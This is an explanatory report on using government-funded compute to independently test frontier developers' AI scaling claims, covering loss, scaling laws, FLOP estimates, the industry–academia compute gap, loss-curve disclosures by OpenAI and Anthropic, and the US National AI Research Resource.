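# Public compute for independently testing claims about frontier AI scaling

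## Training compute, scaling laws and the case for outside testing

Public compute is computing power that a government pays for or arranges and that researchers outside the leading AI companies can use. Those companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers because their models are among the most capable of their time. They make claims about how much their models improve as they use more computing power for training, and few outsiders have the machines to check. Governments have begun to give researchers access to large computers through programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource and the AI supercomputers of Britain and the European Union. Several have also set up AI safety institutes that test models themselves. How far these programmes and institutes can check a developer's claims depends partly on how many operations a test needs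 and how many a public machine can supply.

### A training run and its loss

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls training the most compute-intensive part of AI development.

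Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see during training, and lower is better. Researchers usually calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. At one in five, the loss would be about 1.6. No model can reach zero on ordinary writing, because people do not write fully predictable sentences.

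Nearly all the work in a training run is multiplication and addition. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Chip makers advertise speed, usually in teraFLOPS, which means trillions of these operations per second.

### Scaling laws

Sastry and colleagues write that the general performance of large language models improves predictably as developers apply more compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that expresses this regularity, relating loss to model size, amount of data or training compute. A team at DeepMind made this version standard in 2022:

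L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents a and b set how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, a and b by training a number of models, measuring their losses and fitting the curve, rather than deriving them from theory.

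If a and b were both 0.3 (made-up values), increasing the number of parameters tenfold would halve the size term but leave the data term unchanged, so a developer who enlarges only the model soon gains very little. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so raising both tenfold would take a hundred times the compute and halve the part of the loss above E. Halving it again would take another hundredfold increase in compute. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when N and D are chosen so that a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b.

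The constants apply to one recipe, meaning the architecture, data mixture, optimiser and settings used to train a model. A team that changes the data mixture should expect different constants. A developer trains a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large small-scale runs with the same recipe, then fits the formula to them and uses it to predict a larger run. The extrapolation factor is the compute of the predicted run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. If the largest small run took 10^21 FLOP and the target takes 10^23, the factor is 100. The prediction is stronger evidence if the developer publishes it as a preregistered forecast before the large run ends, because nobody can then adjust the fit to suit the result.

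### Converting parameters and chip time into FLOP

For an ordinary language model, a simple rule gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of the network for each token. For these, the parameter count in the rule should include only the active parameters, the ones used for a given token.

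This kind of calculation matters legally under the European Union's AI Act, because regulators use 10^23 FLOP as one criterion for deciding which models fall under its rules for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples, two of which appear in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In one, the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the same result as the rule of six.

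Public machines award time in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. The conversion is:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

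NVIDIA lists a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) for the SXM version of its H100 chip, which is common in large clusters, at the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training. The figure has an asterisk. According to a footnote in an older datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), starred figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips values that are zero, and fall by half without it. Ordinary training does not use this shortcut, so the correct peak is about 989 teraFLOPS, and using the listed figure would underestimate the chip time by a factor of two. The H100's listed speed doubles for 8-bit arithmetic, so a team that can train stably at 8 bits may get more out of the same award.

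At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 hours on such a chip would provide about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP (10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4). That would train a 3-billion-parameter model on roughly 790 billion tokens, and is about a fifth of what the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example needed. The 40 per cent is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since another of the Commission's examples used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP over 370,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 49 per cent utilisation. A less practised team might get 30 per cent, which would reduce the total to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

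An outsider can estimate a developer's training compute from chip usage or from the model's architecture. The European Commission accepts both methods, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Both require information that frontier developers increasingly withhold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. When neither method is possible, the research group Epoch AI, whose data Stanford HAI used, can infer training compute from a model's benchmark scores. These estimates may be adequate for tracking trends, but they can't be used to test a scaling claim because they assume the link between compute and performance that the test is meant to examine.

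### The 2020 proposal

The case for spending public money on such tests can be traced fairly clearly to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which made ten recommendations for making AI developers' claims easier to verify. It defined a verifiable claim as a statement that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. Its 59 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google and Intel, so the proposal came partly from the industry whose claims were at issue. The last recommendation was that government funding bodies substantially increase their funding of computing power for academics, so that academics could verify industry's claims. Others had already called for more academic compute, but Brundage and colleagues tied it to the specific benefit of letting "financially disinterested parties" check claims about compute-intensive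 systems.

They described four uses for the extra compute. Academics could build open-source alternatives to commercial systems, which a lack of computing power often prevented. They could also examine commercial models more closely by running copies on their own machines, which might uncover problems that remote testing misses. As AI systems grew more complex, testers might need other AI systems to search automatically for failures and hidden biases, and these searches could require a lot of computing power. Finally, researchers could repeat a developer's training to check whether it took as much computing power as the developer said.

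These uses require very different amounts of compute. Examining an existing model mostly means running it, and Brundage and colleagues conceded that this takes less compute than training one, so a tester will not always need resources equal to the developer's. They assumed that more compute would generally help, partly because testers may have to run a model very many times. Checking a claim about compute requirements, however, means training a model. Scaling laws are not among the four uses, but checking a scaling claim also requires training, because the claim is about what happens when somebody trains a larger model and can't be settled by examining a finished one.

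Sastry and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2020 proposal, later wrote that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Brundage and colleagues had been less optimistic, pointing out that AI had no standard method for reporting compute and that a bare count of operations hides differences in numerical precision. The two positions are compatible, because the operator of a cluster can count its chip-hours fairly easily, while an outsider has to rely on the operator's word or repeat the training.

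Companies already gave academics computing time in 2020, and Brundage and colleagues cited schemes run by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They welcomed this support but did not think it could replace public funding. They argued that the schemes were unreliable in the long term because their size and terms would change with each company's commercial fortunes. A more obvious worry is that a company might be unwilling to supply computing time for an experiment that could embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues did not press this point, but it follows from their insistence on disinterested testers.

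They acknowledged that compute on this scale might be expensive, and said that governments should weigh the benefits against other uses of the same public money. They suggested that governments could lower the price by buying in bulk or building their own machines, and left the amount of compute as a question for future research. They also warned that making a claim verifiable does not mean that anyone will verify it, since consumers, citizens and policymakers may never ask. Narrow claims are easier to check than the general ones that people care about most, and a developer whose claim proves false may be powerful enough to carry on regardless. Even if a government funds a large machine for testing such claims, its users may reasonably spend their time on it doing their own research.

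### The gap between industry and academia

Brundage and colleagues treated the compute gap as evident and did not try to measure it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured it with data up to 2022. From about 650 notable models, the paper examined the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs produced around 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and around 10 per cent in the early 2020s, while teams made up only of industry researchers produced about 81 per cent in 2022. At NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, groups with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as groups without them. The largest language-style model from an academically led team at the time, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used less than one per cent of the compute of the largest industry model,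 even though it ran on public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

Besiroglu and colleagues also argued that academics should do the checking because they work at arm's length from the companies and have more incentive to publish unflattering results. There is some evidence that academics are also more open. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, about 81 per cent of all-academic teams released their code, while a statistical model fitted to the data implies about 49 per cent for all-industry teams. The sample is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

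The gap has since grown on most measures. Stanford HAI counted one notable model from academia in 2025 and 87 from industry. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that industry's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, but Epoch AI believes the overall split is representative. The growth rates may matter more than the shares, because the leading industry systems grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold, and at those rates the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

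Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the best recent figures for individual companies, giving each developer's computing capacity as an equivalent number of H100 chips. At the end of 2025 the median estimates were about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, from 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing.

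These numbers give a sense of scale, but they compare a whole company with a single researcher, and OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers. The 10,000 GPU-hours in the worked example would occupy four H100 chips for about three and a half months. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would supply the same chip time in about 21 seconds if all of it could work on one job. Developers also use their research compute for more than the final training run, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. An outside group that matched one large training run would still lack the results of the many smaller runs that the developer used to decide how to set it up.

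Published papers suggest a much milder divide between universities and companies. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. It found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and that computing resources did not correlate strongly with whether the work came from a university or a company. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that language-processing papers with industry involvement reported 84.8 per cent more hardware capacity, which is still less than double. The median paper in 2025 reported 1,248 teraFLOPS, slightly above the peak of a single H100.

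The likely explanation is that companies publish their modest experiments and say little about their largest ones, which makes conference papers a poor guide to frontier training. Reporting is also patchy. Only about 17 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined stated how many GPUs the work used. When they asked authors directly, 46 per cent of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more.

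The same papers provide the best argument against worrying about the gap at all. Chen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in reported hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking, and that hardware explained almost none of the variation in impact. Plenty of good research needs few chips, but this has little bearing on scaling claims, because scale is the subject of the experiment and even a well-designed small study cannot fully replace a large one. How much a small study can establish depends on how well the fitted curves extrapolate.

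More chips alone would not close the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues listed engineering skill among its causes. Large runs need people who can split a model across many chips and repair failures while the run continues, and university groups seldom employ them. Training code is even harder to obtain. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and only four had code under an open-source licence. Even with a very generous allocation of computing time on a shared public machine, a research group could not repeat most of those runs. It could repeat the training of a fully open model, whose makers release the data, code and training logs along with the weights.

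## Which frontier claims an outside experiment could test

Developers make several different claims when they say that scaling works, and each needs its own test. One is that loss falls along a particular curve as training compute grows. Another is that the developer predicted a large model's loss from much smaller models. Developers also describe trends across the models they have built over the years. Finally, they make claims about capability, meaning how well a model does tasks such as programming or mathematics, which customers and governments mostly care about. An outsider with a modest compute allocation could test some of these claims properly. Others need little compute to test, but the test depends on information that only the developer has.

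### The shape of the curve

The simplest scaling claim is that loss falls as a power law over a stated range of training compute. If a team picks the best combination of model size and data at each level of compute, the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens simplifies to:

L(C) = E + k/C^c

C is the training compute, E is still the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and k and c are constants. The exponent c equals ab/(a + b), so if a and b are both 0.3, c is 0.15. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above E by the same proportion. Each drop in loss is therefore a constant fraction of the drop before it, which a tester can check without knowing E.

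Suppose the best models at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP have losses of 3.00, 2.65 and 2.40 (made-up values). The loss drops by 0.35 and then 0.25, a ratio of about 0.71. Under a power law, the next drop should shrink by the same ratio to about 0.18, giving a loss of 2.22 at 10^22 FLOP. If the loss instead fell by an equal amount at each step, with no floor, the result would be 2.15. A result of 2.30 would mean that the curve is flattening faster than a power law allows. These differences are small, so the tester should repeat some of the runs with different random starting values to measure how much the loss varies by chance.

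This experiment fits on a public machine. The tester does not know the best model size in advance, so has to try several at each compute level. Training five sizes at each of five levels, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, would take about 5,100 GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. One run at 10^22 FLOP to check the extrapolation would take another 7,000.

To test a claim about language models in general, the tester needs little from the developer beyond a precise statement of the claim. The statement should give the range of compute, the kind of text, and whether the curve applies to the best model at each level of compute or to models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. To test a claim about particular values of E, k and c, the tester also needs the training recipe and the text used to measure loss, because those constants depend on both. The tester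 should release the loss of every run along with the fitted curve, since researchers have found errors in published scaling laws.

The stated range limits what anyone can conclude, because a power law that holds up to 10^22 FLOP may not hold at 10^25. A public allocation of this size cannot test a developer's claim if it concerns only the largest runs.

### Forecasts of a named run

The best-known claim to have forecast a large training run concerns GPT-4. In the model's March 2023 technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way. The largest of these used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal codebase, which was not part of the training data. It said that it made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results.

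The same report described a forecast, with an extrapolation factor of 1,000, of how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups of difficulty based on how smaller models had done on them. The predictions were mostly close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, such as accuracy on one reasoning task, which had fallen as models grew but rose again with GPT-4.

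An extrapolation factor of 10,000 is impressive if the account is accurate, but outsiders cannot check it. The report left out the model's size, training compute, dataset and training method, and its chart of the forecast gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI published the forecast after the run had finished, so it was not preregistered, and readers have to trust OpenAI about when it made the prediction. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register such predictions before training large models in future.

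An outside team could properly test the claim without training GPT-4 again. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in which case the largest model used to fit the curve took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1,400 GPU-hours on H100 chips. With the training recipe and the held-out text, the team could train the smaller models itself, fit the curve and record a prediction. OpenAI could then let an independent party confirm GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI would have to hand over its most valuable secrets, but the computing would be quite affordable.

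For future runs, a cheaper test would protect the recipe and require no outside chips. Before training ends, the developer writes down its forecast and publishes a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that would expose any later change. When the run finishes, the developer releases the document and an independent party confirms the final loss. This would show that the developer can forecast its own runs but would not reveal its forecasting method.

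An outside team could also imitate the exercise on a smaller scale, with the same extrapolation factor of 10,000. It would fit a curve to models trained with up to 10^18 FLOP, each taking less than one GPU-hour, and use it to predict the result of a 10^22 FLOP run. Success would show that forecasts across that range are possible, but it would be only indirect evidence about GPT-4.

### Trends across successive models

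A trend claim relates loss to time rather than to compute. The claim is that each new model predicts text better than the last, at a fairly steady rate. Frontier developers rarely publish the figures needed to check this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published such figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) and proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure for shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and log-perplexity, the number OpenAI reports, is loss itself. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

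OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists OpenAI's later losses and Anthropic's in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Anthropic's was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November.

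Loss has fallen a long way at both companies, but not steadily. Cotra and Denain, working for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple ranges from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, and that METR sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic. This agrees with a rough calculation from the Anthropic figures above, which shows loss falling by about 0.020 a year until April 2026 and by about 0.043 a year from then until November. The weaker claim in Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) fits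 the data much better than any claim of steady decline.

The reason for the change of pace is harder to establish. A pseudonymous forum user suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's curve reflects a delay in scaling up pretraining (the initial training on text). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale it up for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time to a model released around March 2026, and quickly enlarged its runs after that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Both companies plotted loss against date, and neither curve shows how much compute, data or new technique went into each point. Without that information, outsiders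 cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from scale.

Both companies measured loss on their own private code, which in OpenAI's case was a fixed set of files from its codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, explains OpenAI's choice. A model that has memorised more will look more intelligent if the test text resembles its training text, and OpenAI knows that its private code is not on the internet. The codebase is therefore a very good test for OpenAI, but nobody else can repeat the measurement because the code is private.

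The two curves cannot be compared directly because the companies used different text, and some code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. If both companies report loss in natural logarithms per token, GPT-6.2 Astra typically gave the correct token a probability of about 47 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, which would make its figure about 79 per cent. Yet the two models score 176.4 and 179.4 respectively on Anthropic's index of capability. The gap in loss almost certainly comes from the text or the units, so it is not evidence of a lead for Anthropic.

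Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause a further problem because loss is an average per token. For example, one model's tokeniser might split a file of a million characters into 250,000 tokens, with a loss of 0.80 per token and so a total loss of 200,000. Another model's tokeniser might split the same file into 200,000 tokens, with a loss of 0.95 per token and a total of 190,000. The second model predicts the file better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing each total by the number of characters would make the models comparable. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the company's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would distort the curve even within one company.

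According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Even that comparison depends on whether the fall in loss is measured in absolute or relative terms. Between each company's strongest released model and its unreleased November model, OpenAI's loss fell more in absolute terms (0.029, against 0.012 at Anthropic), but Anthropic's fell more as a share of its starting value (about 5 per cent, against about 4 per cent at OpenAI). Timing is safer to compare, and both companies' losses began to fall faster in 2026.

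A tester could check these curves without training any models. They would run each base model (the model after pretraining but before later training) on the same fresh text and record the probability it gave to each correct token. Even if OpenAI's 13 models each had a trillion active parameters and the text ran to 10 million tokens, the job would take fewer than 200 H100 GPU-hours.

The tester would need access to every base model, including old ones that the developer may no longer keep ready to run. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines and return only the probabilities, if somebody confirmed which model produced them. The tester would also need to know how each tokeniser works, and when each model's training data ended so that the test text was new to all of them. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's point that a developer can shift a model's measured loss by changing how it lowers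 the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the parameters) near the end of training, or how it formats the test text. These choices need not harm the finished product. Kaplan was objecting to the use of loss as a limit on development, but the same problem applies to an audit.

To show that the trend came from scale, the developer would also have to disclose the compute used for each point. Anthropic has disclosed only part of this. According to 机器之心, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

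### Capability and reinforcement learning

Pachocki also wrote, according to overfeed.news, that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Outsiders can't test this claim as it stands, because only OpenAI can measure a model's loss on that dataset and "transformative" has no agreed threshold. They can test the underlying idea that models with similar loss have similar abilities, and Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against it.

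Kaplan used an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the cases as 机器之心 reports them. OpenAI's losses can be compared with one another but not with Anthropic's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
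| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which has almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss. The main reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so its improvements do not appear in the loss curve.

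Models can also improve substantially with little extra training compute. Epoch AI, in an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compared GPT-4o with a version of o1 that spends longer on each answer. Accuracy rose from 48 to 77 per cent on difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent extra training compute. With an exponent c of 0.15, using 10 per cent more compute for pretraining would have reduced the part of the loss above E by only 1.4 per cent. More detail is public about DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute.

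Loss is still informative when the later training is similar. Across Anthropic's three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026, loss fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225, while capability scores rose from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3. The relationship is loose even here, since the released Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss than the August model (0.243 versus 0.238) but also a higher score (177.4 versus 175.8). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

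An independent analysis of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a sense of how much capability can improve without a change in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured how fast reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose over time when the perplexity of the base model stayed the same. They rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result did not depend much on whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other training data. Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over to closed models, but he was able to test a claim about the link between loss and capability without a frontier developer's help.

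METR has proposed another reason why loss and capability can diverge. Its researchers noticed that progress on capability indices did not speed up in early 2026 when OpenAI's progress on loss did. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that models differ in how well they turn additional output tokens into better answers, and that the indices let models use output tokens freely. A tester who ignores this could mistake a longer answer for a better-trained model. Tools pose a similar problem. Epoch AI found that o3 does considerably better on some tests when it can use tools, with no further training.

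A scaling test of capability therefore has to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. A team could take three fully open models of different sizes and apply the same reinforcement learning to each, saving copies along the way and testing every copy with the same tools and the same limit on output tokens. If pretraining had taken 10^21, 4 × 10^21 and 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, reinforcement learning with a fifth as much compute for each model would take about 2,700 H100 GPU-hours in total at 40 per cent utilisation. Models spend much of this stage generating answers, which usually uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, so the true figure would probably be several times higher, which is still within reach of a public allocation.

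The experiment could show how ability depends on the two kinds of compute for these models and tasks, but it could verify a developer's claim about its own reinforcement learning only if the developer supplied the practice tasks, the scoring rules and the compute used at each stage. Scores also depend on test settings. In the scores Kaplan published, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

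### The objection from different recipes

The main objection to outside testing is that an outsider almost never has a frontier developer's recipe, and a team that trains a different architecture on different data is testing a different claim. If its model's loss falls smoothly, the team has shown that some recipe scales, which few people doubted. If the loss levels off, the developer can reply that the team chose poor data or tuned its optimiser badly. On this view, neither result is evidence about the developer's model, and the public has paid for an experiment that could not have changed anyone's mind.

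An outside experiment that uses a different training recipe cannot confirm or refute the performance a developer reports for a given amount of compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment about older models, compares three model families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia needed roughly ten times as much compute as DeepMind's Gopher to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Someone who used the Pythia recipe to check how much compute Gopher needed for its score would have overestimated it about tenfold.

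The objection that an outside experiment used a different recipe is much weaker against claims meant to hold for many recipes. People who say that language models improve predictably with compute don't usually limit the claim to one company's models. They use it to predict what competitors will build or to justify rules that apply to every developer. Such a claim has to hold for other people's recipes if they are competent, so a clear failure with one of them counts as evidence against it.

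One testable claim is that, between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, the loss of any well-tuned model trained on ordinary web text follows a power law with a floor. To test it, three teams would publish different training recipes in advance and agree on what "well-tuned" means, for example that neither doubling nor halving the learning rate improves the loss of the smaller models. Each team would train a series of models with increasing compute, up to 10^21 FLOP, and publish a forecast of the loss at 10^22 FLOP with a margin of error. It would then train the 10^22 FLOP model. The experiment would take about 12,000 GPU-hours per team, or roughly 36,000 in total.

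If all three forecasts succeed, the general claim has passed a test it could have failed. If one fails, the team can look for a fault and repeat the run, and a successful repair would suggest that the definition of "well-tuned" was too loose. If all three final models have much higher losses than forecast, blaming the recipes becomes hard to defend, because it requires finding three separate faults that the agreed checks missed. A defender of the general claim could still argue that some recipe follows a power law, but that claim is much weaker and offers little guidance to anyone who does not have the recipe.

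OpenAI's claim that it forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute concerns one private run, so an outside experiment cannot settle it. OpenAI said it had developed training methods that behave predictably at different scales, which makes the recipe part of the claim. Suppose an outside team uses its own recipe to forecast the loss of a 10^22 FLOP run from models of up to 10^18 FLOP. If the error is 1 per cent, OpenAI's account becomes more believable, but the company could still have made several forecasts and reported the best one. If the error is 10 per cent, OpenAI can reasonably say that its own methods were better. A public machine a hundred times larger would not rule out either possibility.

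To settle the matter, an assessor would need the dated forecast, the losses of all the small runs (including any that OpenAI left out of the fit) and the record of the final measurement. These files are on a company's servers, and even if an assessor gets access, the public may not learn what they contain. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

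## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main US programme for giving computing time to AI researchers outside the big companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits. NAIRR matches researchers with time on machines that universities, government laboratories and companies run. Those machines could handle most of the experiments described in the previous section, but none of the projects that NSF has publicised tested a developer's scaling claim.

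### From the task force to the operations centre

NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) estimated that a full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

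Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for computers, data and software. The Task Force proposed spending $750 million on new resources every two years and using each resource for six years, so some of the equipment would always be fairly new. The organisation running NAIRR day to day would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators would get $5 million a year.

The Task Force wanted NAIRR to have both capacity, meaning the ability to serve many users, and capability, meaning the ability to train resource-intensive models. These aims conflict when chips are scarce. A thousand small awards can use up a machine that could have trained one large model, and some scaling claims can only be tested at that size.

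In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, and it opened on 24 January 2024. The pilot offered time on existing machines, including Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Delta in Illinois, and Frontera and Lonestar6 in Texas (Taylor, 2024, *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that only a portion of Delta was available through the pilot. The first round of awards went to 35 projects (DOE, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*).

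The pilot had a two-year term, and members of both parties proposed the CREATE AI Act to make NAIRR permanent. The bill passed a Senate committee in July 2024 and a House committee that September, as Axios (2024) reported, but Congress ended its session without enacting it. Members reintroduced it, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. A draft federal AI bill from the same month would also establish NAIRR in law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The committee votes suggest that NAIRR faces little opposition in Congress, but a law establishing the programme would not by itself pay for any chips, because Congress appropriates money separately.

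The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it running without waiting for the bill, and on 1 September announced a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), and NSF is giving the operations centre $35 million over five years.

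### Money for coordination and money for chips

The $35 million pays for coordination. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the centre's tasks, which include running a single national portal, training and supporting users, coordinating the organisations that supply computing time, and moving suitable parts of the pilot into the permanent programme. The list does not include buying computers. The award is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the Task Force wanted for a similar job.

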